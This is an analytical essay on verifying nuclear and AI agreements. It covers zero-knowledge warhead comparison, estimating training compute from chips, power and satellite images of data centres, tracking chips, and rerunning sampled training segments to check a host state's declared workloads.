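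For warheads, the buckets become neutron detectors. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure:

1. The two sides take a reference warhead at random from a deployment site, and seal it and the items for inspection in containers.
2. They agree on a number, *N*max, which is the count a detector would reach with nothing in the neutron beam.
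3. The inspector announces which angles and detector positions to use.
4. The host works out, in private, how many counts each detector would record behind a genuine warhead. It then exposes the detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference from *N*max.
5. The host presents the preloaded detectors in pairs, under opaque covers. The inspector decides which one goes behind the reference warhead and which one behind the test item.
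6. The two sides expose both objects to the same number of neutrons and count the results.

The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid above its boiling point. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain, so a second exposure adds to the first. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

For a single detector, or pixel, *N*max might be set at 1,000. The host knows that about 700 bubbles will form behind a real warhead, so it preloads 300. The inspector learns nothing about the 700, because the total comes to about 1,000, which the inspector could have predicted before the test.

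As in New START's neutron test, chance makes the total vary by about its square root, here 32. This variation must not reveal the secret either. If the host preloaded exactly 300 bubbles every time, only the other 700 would vary, and the typical variation would be √700, or about 26. After enough measurements, an inspector could infer the 700 from the 26. The host avoids this by letting the preload vary randomly too. The sum of the two random counts then behaves like a single random count that averages 1,000.

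Suppose the host substitutes an object that lets more neutrons through and produces 800 bubbles. With a preload of 300, the total is about 1,100, which exceeds the expected figure by roughly three times the typical variation. The host could hide the substitution by preloading 200 bubbles instead, but it does not know which detector the inspector will put behind the fake.

| What the host preloads | Total behind the real warhead | Total behind the fake |
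|---|---|---|
| 300 in both detectors | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 200 in both detectors | 900 | 1,000 |
| 300 in one and 200 in the other, and the inspector pairs them as the host hopes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 in one and 200 in the other, and the inspector pairs them the other way | 900 | 1,100 |

A cheating host must therefore rely on chance. If the inspector chooses randomly between two complete sets of detectors each round, the host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in the first round and a one in 32 chance of escaping it for five rounds, assuming that the test always detects a mismatch.

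A real test would use many detectors, since a single reading of 1,100 could occur by chance. Glaser and colleagues simulated a test object containing tungsten rings and a fake with lead in place of the tungsten. They set the test so that 5% of genuine objects would fail and need another measurement. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed fewer than 1% of the fakes.

Detecting smaller changes requires more bubbles. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, simulate the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total. The related simulations used an *N*max of 5,000, which reduces the typical variation from about 3.2% of the count to 1.4%.

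### Tests with real objects

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. They placed seven preloaded detectors behind the cubes, repeated each comparison ten times and added up the bubbles. The expected total was 1,191 per detector.

When the cubes matched the reference, the counts were about as even as chance would predict, and a matching object would give counts at least that uneven 47% of the time. When the researchers swapped the pattern from left to right, added a steel cube, or removed one, the counts were so uneven that a matching object would produce them less than once in a trillion tests. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. A matching object would give counts at least that uneven 1.3% of the time, so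 this fake would fail a test that rejects 5% of genuine objects but pass one that rejects 1%.

These percentages do not show how often the method would miss a fake, which would take many more trials to measure. Philippe and colleagues instead calculated a cheating host's chances if a mismatch escapes notice with probability β. Among *n* objects, including the reference, the host's chance of getting away with it is at most

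1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

The first term is the chance that the inspector happens to pair every object with the preload the host intended. For ten objects and an assumed β of 10%, the total is 19%. A second independent round would reduce it to about 4%.

The cubes contained no nuclear material, and the researchers measured them at only one angle and one neutron energy. Neutrons of that energy show shape and density well but distinguish isotopes poorly, so the test might not detect a host replacing bomb-grade uranium with ordinary uranium. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own set of energies. Their experiment showed that this technique can detect differences in isotopes as well as shape.

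*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest demonstration, which uses neutrons that the objects themselves emit. The detector sits behind a moving mask whose antisymmetric pattern blocks one object where it exposes the other. Two identical objects therefore give a steady count, with no need for a preload. The team demonstrated one correct match and one correct rejection, and developed procedures for getting such equipment accepted in nuclear facilities. This is progress towards practical use, but one success of each kind gives little information about error rates.

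### What a failed test gives away

The method protects the secret only when the measurement goes as planned. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, describes several ways the secret could leak. If the neutron source did not switch on, the detectors would contain only their preloads. The inspector could then subtract these from *N*max to obtain the picture of the warhead. A slightly misplaced container would leave visible edges in the results, and errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, but a rejection reveals part of the preload.

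Glaser told Davinroy that this risk deters cheating, since a host that presents a fake may expose its own secret. He is right about hosts that cheat, but an honest host with a misaligned container would run the same risk.

One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before reading their counts. The inspector can still see that some counts are wrong but cannot reconstruct the image. Glaser and Goldston also suggest photographing the detectors and leaving the film undeveloped while the host checks the detectors in private. If the host finds no leak, it releases the detectors, and the inspector uses the film to confirm that nobody has altered them. The film fixes the data before anyone reveals them, so it serves as a physical version of a commitment. The weakness is that a host could withhold a result that exposed its cheating and claim to be protecting a secret.

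### Finding one genuine warhead

Even a perfect comparison shows only that two objects are alike. Marleau and colleagues point out that if all the declared items matched, they could still all be empty containers. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), they conclude that the method "essentially pushes the problem of warhead authentication elsewhere".

A reasonable way to get a genuine reference warhead is to take one from a deployed missile. A state that relies on its missiles to deter an attack is unlikely to fit many of them with dummies, and it would not know which missile the inspectors would choose. The inspectors would then have to seal or watch the warhead from the silo to the test room, and keep track of it between tests if they wanted to reuse it. They could also include several randomly chosen deployed warheads in a large batch. If at least one is genuine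 and all the items match, they are all genuine.

This works less well for retired warheads, because each type needs its own reference and missiles no longer carry the retired types. Participants at a British-Norwegian workshop in 2011 called this the "initialization problem". It remains a bigger obstacle than detector design, because better measurements cannot show that the reference warhead was real.

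### From warheads to model weights

Two copies of a model's weights are much easier to compare than two warheads, even though weights give off no radiation for inspectors to measure. The host can run a file of weights through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Identical files always produce the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The comparison involves no random noise, and nobody has a practical way to recover the weights from the fingerprint or to make a different file that matches it.

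This exactness can also be a drawback, because a hash cannot show that two models are nearly the same. If a company rounds a model's weights to save memory, the model may behave almost as before, but its hash will be entirely different. Two warheads of the same type also differ slightly, but the parties can agree on a tolerance when comparing them.

A fingerprint cannot show where a file came from. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track declared warheads while keeping the records secret. Such a system could detect changes to the records, but it could not show that a declared object was a warhead. Similarly, a host could submit the fingerprint of a small, harmless model and not declare a larger one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests checking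 that the weights under evaluation are the same ones the host uses in training or deployment, which is similar to taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile.

Random selection works well for software, because a host can commit to thousands of records before the inspector chooses which to check. But software has no equivalent of bubble detectors, because any test of the weights must run on a computer. Both sides would therefore again need electronics they trust. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

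The biggest difference between warheads and model weights is that weights can be copied perfectly. An inspector who watches a crew dismantle a real warhead knows that the host has one fewer, but watching the host delete a file doesn't show whether copies remain elsewhere. An AI agreement therefore cannot count models as a treaty counts warheads, which is another reason to count chips instead.

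## Estimating training compute from buildings, power and chips

A count of AI chips limits how much training their owner could have done, and an inspector can work out that limit without seeing any software. The calculation multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each one, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (their utilisation), and the running time. For 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it gives

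100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Developers estimate the same quantity from the model instead of the chips. The usual formula is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the compute, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, which makes 2*N*. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4*N* more. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and *N* then counts only that part.)

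The two results nearly match, so a host that declared this model would have a plausible explanation for what those chips did. The inspector knows only the chips and the time. The same chips could have trained a model half the size on twice the data in the same time, so the inspector can learn little about the model's design from the total.

An inspector who does not know the utilisation has to assume 100%, which raises the total to 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Utilisation in real training runs is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly achieve about 50%. The full-utilisation figure is therefore an upper bound, and is most useful for showing that a small site could not have crossed a threshold. Even at full speed, a host would need about 12,900 of these chips to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but only about 3,200 if it had a year.

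### Counting fans from above

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. The research group Epoch AI has a database of AI data centres, and its guide to the database, *Methodology*, explains how to use the cooling equipment to estimate what a building contains.

The researchers distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

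Analysts estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units and fans, which requires images with pixels of 30 cm or less, about as sharp as the Open Skies Treaty allows. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates the cooling capacity in megawatts from the fans. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the estimate was 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit. A small correction for heat from power supplies and lighting then gives the IT power, the electricity the computing equipment can draw.

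The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power per chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip including its share of the server. A building with 120 MW of IT power could therefore hold about 100,000 H100s.

These estimates are good enough to tell a giant site from a medium one. Product specifications leave room for errors of up to a factor of two, but where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model's estimate with another figure, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

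Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. These companies were not trying to mislead analysts who use satellite images, and a state that was trying could presumably mislead them more.

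The method also works in China, but with more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from bare ground in October 2023. The researchers treated coloured smears around a building's fans as a sign that it was running, since moving fans can leave smears when a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. They also looked for water vapour and parked cars, and read local government announcements. By August 2026, they estimated 170 MW of IT power and as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. The computing estimate is less certain because it also depends on which Huawei chips are inside and on a report that the area's racks are 76% full.

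Two governments would need to agree on how to interpret satellite images of data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method lacks a detailed explanation of how to analyse the images, and that a rival model from the firm SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers.

### How the errors multiply

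The type of chip matters even more than the power. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data centre, with 1,246 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 1,475,000 H100s. That is about 1,180 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 480 at Horinger. An inspector who mistook one kind of site for the other would misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

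Suppose a building ran for 90 days, and satellite images suggest it has 120 MW of IT power. The table allows for the power estimate to be off by a factor of 1.4, uses Horinger and Colossus 2 as the extremes for chip type, and counts each H100 as 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| | Low case | Central case | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 86 MW | 120 MW | 168 MW |
| H100s' worth of computing per MW | 480 | 830 | 1,180 |
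| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| Compute in 90 days | just under 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

With a threshold of 10²⁶, the same photograph could be consistent with a host that has nothing to declare or one that has exceeded it by a factor of 15. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction by chance, but a host that wants to mislead can choose its chips and cooling equipment to make them do so.

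The choice of unit can also nearly double the estimate. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and almost twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because it believes most frontier training runs use them. A treaty would have to specify which kind counts towards the limit.

### Permits and electricity meters

American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that this relationship is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites. Many governments don't publish such permits.

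If the host agreed to a meter at the site's boundary, inspectors could see how much electricity the site used. Average use is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a meter would narrow the estimate. The reading would include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total power capacity at about 1.3 times its IT power.

Converting energy into operations is harder, because the energy each operation takes depends on the size of the numbers, how much data the chip moves and how fast it runs. The weather can also matter. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's chips ran 1–2% faster or slower depending on the time of day while training Llama 3. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chip efficiency of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same training run would need only a quarter of the electricity after three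 years, so a treaty limit in megawatt-hours would soon be out of date.

One of Baker and colleagues' proposals avoids most of this with a meter on each server that counts only the hours its chips are active. Suppose a host declares a single run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, which the inspector takes as the best achievable, the run needs about 83 million chip-hours. If 100,000 chips were active for 90 days, they used 216 million chip-hours. The host must explain the other 133 million, enough for a second run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

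An honest host with inefficient software would also have unexplained chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such a host technical help to become more efficient, but few governments would want to help a rival train AI faster. To check the host's explanation, inspectors would also need evidence of what the chips computed.

### Following chips from the factory

Production and sales figures give a total to compare with the chips at known sites. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026. Epoch AI worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because companies often don't disclose exact sales.

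When a country keeps its chip production secret, the supply of a scarce component can put an upper limit on estimates of it. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

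Subtracting the chips at known sites from the total should show how many are missing, much as a material balance does at an enrichment plant. In both cases, a small percentage error in a large total can be a significant quantity. An error of 1% in a total of 15 million is 150,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three weeks at 40% utilisation. The actual gap is far larger than 1%. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 30% and 79%. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that the group has not yet studied, so the gap doesn't measure how much anyone is hiding.

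Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from manufacture, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Owners would register their chips and where they are kept, and report any sale. Inspectors would check a random sample at each data centre. Seals and cameras would help show whether anyone had moved or tampered with the chips between visits.

The sample can be small. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 registered chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance is 26%. This works only if the host can't put a copied serial number on another device, so Baker and colleagues suggest identifiers that are hard to fake. The sample also doesn't reveal chips that were never registered. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest checking a building's design during construction,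 as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to make sure there are no hidden rooms.

A chip's response time could also help prove where it is. If a chip answers a message from a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km of the server, because the message and reply cannot travel faster than light. Inspectors would not need to enter the building, and would learn only the chip's approximate location. But each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state, and expect more secure ones to take at least two years to develop.

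The millions of chips already in use are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central record of them. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, aims to track 98.5% of chips (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). The remaining 1.5% of the January 2026 stock would be about 225,000 H100s, which would be much less dangerous scattered among small owners than held by one government.

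*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending Plan A, compares the plan's rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, which also require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison is fair on paperwork, but pharmacies don't have to show their stock to a foreign rival. The essay's guess is that the rules might raise chip prices by a few percent.

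A state that registers its chips shows the other side how many it has and where to bomb them. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union took a similar risk when they shared the locations of their nuclear bases. The register could reveal that a state is short of chips, although it does not expose model weights.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres may work if the sites that matter have more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide a site with 5,000. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have the capacity for more than that. At 40% utilisation, a cluster this size would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and twenty of them working together would take about a month.

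Several clusters can train one model together if each trains its own copy on different data and they regularly combine their changes. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, using its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart argue that a state set on cheating would accept a 30% higher cost to split a run among 20 sites. Training over slower connections has a much weaker record. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on phones and home computers would take 5–10% of the world's supply of these devices, more than any government could collect in secret.

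Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings as supplements, because a host could evade them even if inspectors did everything well. They rely more on tracking chips and on the people who would know about a hidden site. For example, a state could build a data centre underwater to avoid satellites, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees might reveal the project.

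To make talking safer, they suggest that the host regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors control. All visits would be the same length, so that a whistleblower's would not stand out. Employees could compare the host's declarations with what they knew from their own work. They could pass on only a small amount of information, to protect trade secrets. The inspectors could also offer rewards or asylum. A host might leave the staff of a secret site off the list of employees, but inspectors could look for missing names in publications and on social media.

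Large projects are harder to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. If each of 500 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 92%. With 30 people it would be 14%. In practice, people's decisions to report are not independent, and a government can pick people who share a reason to stay silent.

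Inspectors could also interview employees and look for inconsistencies. Governments could use spies, intercepted communications and hacking, which don't require the host's permission, but other countries may find the results hard to check.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of both, and of intelligence work, "unclear", because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They add that projects may need fewer people as AI takes over engineering work. Their caution seems better justified for a secret state project with carefully chosen staff, although neither view can be tested on a real AI agreement.

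AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more confidently that inspectors who worked in laboratories and data centres, questioned employees and examined the hardware would make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That may be true where inspectors are present, but a state that wanted to cheat would use a site without them.

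### The same chips can serve customers

Even a complete inventory of chips would not show what they were being used for. Using a finished model takes about 2*N* operations per token, because the weights are not updated. The 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example at the start could train a model with a trillion weights or process about 155 trillion tokens for customers of an existing model that size.

Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a site, let alone for what, because companies keep many of their rental agreements secret.

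As sites grow, their capacity becomes an even weaker guide to their use. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could now reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days, so it could break the agreement and still serve customers for the other 363 days of the year.

### Capping capacity or switching it off

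A treaty could limit how many chips a country has instead of how it uses them. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would then only have to check declared ownership and look for undeclared clusters. Inspectors would have no access to model weights.

A lower cap would force a country to give up more of its AI services. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be impossible within a year only if the country had no more than about 3,200 H100s in total, or 0.02% of the world's stock in January 2026, and it would then have to give up most of those services. A cap of a million H100s would let many of them continue, but would also allow up to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, 300 times the threshold. A cap is therefore better suited to slowing the growth of the largest models than to enforcing a threshold that countries passed long ago.

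Baker and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could demand a temporary shutdown while they investigate a suspected violation. The shutdown would be fairly easy to check, since meter readings would drop and the fans would stop, but it would not affect a hidden site.

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, of which about $32 billion was for computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, a 90-day shutdown would waste about $1.6 billion of its value, not counting lost revenue. A government that agreed to such shutdowns would also have to worry about a rival making false accusations just to impose that cost.

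## Checking declared workloads by rerunning samples and monitoring network traffic

Chip counts and electricity meters don't show what a host's chips computed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that confirming declared work requires a rerun or a checkable record of the training. If the host kept such records for every job, an inspector could pick a few pieces of the work at random and have a machine rerun them to check whether they give the recorded results.

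### From ownership disputes to treaties

The method began as a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that developers keep a log of the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. A thief who copied only the final weights would have no log, and the researchers hoped that forging one would take about as much computation as training the model. To check a log, a verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next stretch of training, and compares the result with the next saved set. Jia and colleagues checked the stretches where the weights changed most, because a forged log has to jump to the stolen weights at some point.

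Repeating the same training run rarely gives exactly the same result, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that forgery takes less computation than had been hoped. They published a way to craft training data that makes false training steps pass within that tolerance.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned the idea into a plan for checking compliance with treaties. Each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model's weights was in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the host would have to match each saved copy to the records of a declared training run. The two sides would then verify together, without exposing the data, that retraining from those records reproduces the saved weights. A copy that matched no declared run would be evidence of an undeclared run.

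Unlike a simple check of the host's own logs, this plan can expose a run that the host didn't declare. But it needs chips whose built-in software the host can't alter. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested checks that need much less computing than retraining, though they still require snapshots of the weights, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A model briefly does slightly better on examples it has just trained on. If a host says that a snapshot was taken right after training on a certain batch of data, the model should predict that batch unusually well. If the host secretly used other data, the effect will be missing. The researchers also had the host fix its random starting numbers in advance, so that it could not search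 for ones that gave a convenient result. In their experiments on language models, the tests caught every then-known attack on proof-of-learning logs.

### Committing first and choosing afterwards

An inspection of a training run based on these ideas would go roughly as follows:

1. During the run, the host saves snapshots of the weights and logs the data, code and random numbers behind each segment of training.
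2. It gives the inspector a commitment to each record straight away, in the form of a hash.
3. Later, the two sides choose some segments at random.
4. The host loads the starting weights, data and code for those segments into a rerunning machine, which checks them against the hashes.
5. The machine repeats each segment and compares the weights it gets with the host's next snapshot.
6. It releases only whether they match.

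A host that knew in advance which segments the inspector would check could report only those honestly. To prevent this, each side can pick a secret number and send the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which segments to check. Neither side can control the result because each fixed its own number before learning the other's.

The host can send one hash instead of millions. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one is left. That last hash commits the host to every record. To prove later that a particular record was among a million, the host shows about 20 of the intermediate hashes.

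Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments are false. One random pick misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* picks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, provided there are many more segments than picks. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 samples give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tabulates other cases in a working paper of June 2026, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*:

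| Samples checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost certain | 95% |

The number of samples needed to detect a given fraction of hidden computing does not depend on the size of the site, but 1% of a larger site's computing allows a larger secret run. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two days, or about 0.5% of a year, and an inspector would need about 560 samples to have a 95% chance of catching it. The segments must also contain roughly equal amounts of computing, or a host could pack a large secret run into a few of them.

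Shavit and Cankaya both assume a "covert adversary", meaning a host that will cheat only if it can still look honest. Such a host has no reason to cheat once the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the gain from cheating. If the penalty is ten times the gain, a detection chance just over 10% is enough. Deterrence therefore depends on the other government imposing the penalty, which Admiral Radford doubted in 1956.

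### What a rerun costs

Suppose 100,000 chips train a model for 90 days and complete one training step every ten seconds, or about 780,000 steps. Repeating 300 steps would take the whole cluster 50 minutes. A guarded machine with 1,000 of the same chips would need about three and a half days.

Storage is a bigger problem. Repeating a training step requires the exact weights from just before it, along with running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, this could come to about 14 terabytes. Saving that much every hour for 90 days would take about 30 petabytes, which a company with 100,000 AI chips could afford. Saving it at every step would take 360 times as much storage.

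With hourly snapshots, the host would have to recreate the weights for a step between snapshots by repeating every step since the previous one. This would take an average of 180 steps per sample, so 300 samples would require repeating about 7% of the original run. The host could repeat these steps on its own cluster if it had committed to a hash of the weights at every step. It could also save snapshots more often so that it had fewer steps to repeat. The inspector can't reduce this work by checking only the first step after each snapshot, because the host could then cheat on the other steps.

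Answers to customers take much less computing time to check. A model normally generates one token at a time, but a machine checking a recorded answer can process all the tokens together and calculate how likely the model was to choose each one.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits for most sums, but they add up billions of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

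When a chatbot gives two possible next tokens almost the same score, a tiny difference in the calculation can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. The rerunning machine can avoid this by following the recorded tokens and checking its prediction for each one separately. In training, each step starts from the results of the previous one, so small differences can build up over a long segment.

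Inspectors could allow for these differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets customers check a company's training or use of a model. It compares hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the records, then repeats the calculation and accepts any result within a numerical tolerance. The system suits a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model, but a government that wants to hide a training run may look for ways to exploit the tolerance.

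*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes some of those ways: a host could hide messages in small changes to its outputs, alter its software without saying so, or slip undeclared requests into the batches that its chips process together. The paper proposes reproducing the original calculation exactly. It finds that two widely used programs for running language models give repeatable results, although the results change with conditions such as batch size. If the host records those conditions, a rerun can match every bit, provided the software avoids operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

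Cankaya says the host would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the service is running, and it is a single number. The rerun can use different chips if a program imitates the order in which the original chips added numbers. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model with four billion weights, but has not yet made the program efficient.

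This makes numerical mismatch look solvable for inference. Training spreads each sum over many more chips, so the host would have to fix or record more of the order in which numbers are added. A demonstration on one small model doesn't show how much that would slow a large training run.

Hardware faults would still cause some mismatches. If an honest host fails one check in 100,000 for this reason, and inspectors make 10,000 checks a day, there will be a false alarm about every ten days. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system beforehand, learn what typical faults look like, and agree on how to investigate them. A commenter on the overview objected that the false-alarm rate comes from the detector itself and limits what any investigation could establish. If the rerunning machine caused the mismatch, it would probably disappear when the check was repeated. A fault in the original run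 is harder to deal with because it stays in the record and may look just like cheating.

### Who builds the machine that runs the weights

The machine that reruns a segment must process the model's weights, because a training step turns one set of weights into another, and recomputing a chatbot's answer requires the model that produced it. Recomputation therefore cannot meet the strictest standard of verification without weight inspection, under which no verification machine may process the weights. Whether it meets the looser standard, under which no inspector can read the weights, depends on who builds the machine and who controls what leaves it.

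*Trusting What You Cannot See* uses a trusted execution environment, the part of a commercial processor that does confidential computing, so both sides must trust the company that made the processor. A bank renting a model may accept that, but China would have little reason to trust an American chip with its most valuable weights, and the United States might worry that China could break into a chip in its possession.

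*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, offers three ways to do the recomputation without either party trusting the other's hardware. In the first, the host's machine reruns the computation inside an enclosure controlled by the inspector, which should prevent anyone from sending the machine the recorded answer to repeat. In the second, the inspector's machine reruns it inside an enclosure controlled by the host, so that the machine cannot send the weights to the inspector. The third replaces the enclosed machine with a zero-knowledge proof.

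The first arrangement protects the host better because no foreign machine ever handles the weights, but the inspector can't read the program inside the enclosure and may not be able to tell whether the host trained a model or just ran one. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to tell from outside. It argues that inference naturally splits into separate compartments, while training a frontier model cannot be split this way. An answer to a customer depends on a fixed model and one conversation of at most a few megabytes, whereas weights from late in a training run depend on trillions of tokens. If every output can be reproduced from a small input with little computation, the inspector has evidence that the outputs did not come from a large training run, without learning what the model is or what it wrote.

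Cankaya would use at least three machines, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They would differ in hardware and software and sit in a sealed room inside the host's data centre. Each would receive the same records and run the same check. A result could leave the room only if all the machines produced it, and both sides would receive a copy. The inspector's machine could not send the weights to the inspector, because the others would not produce the same message.

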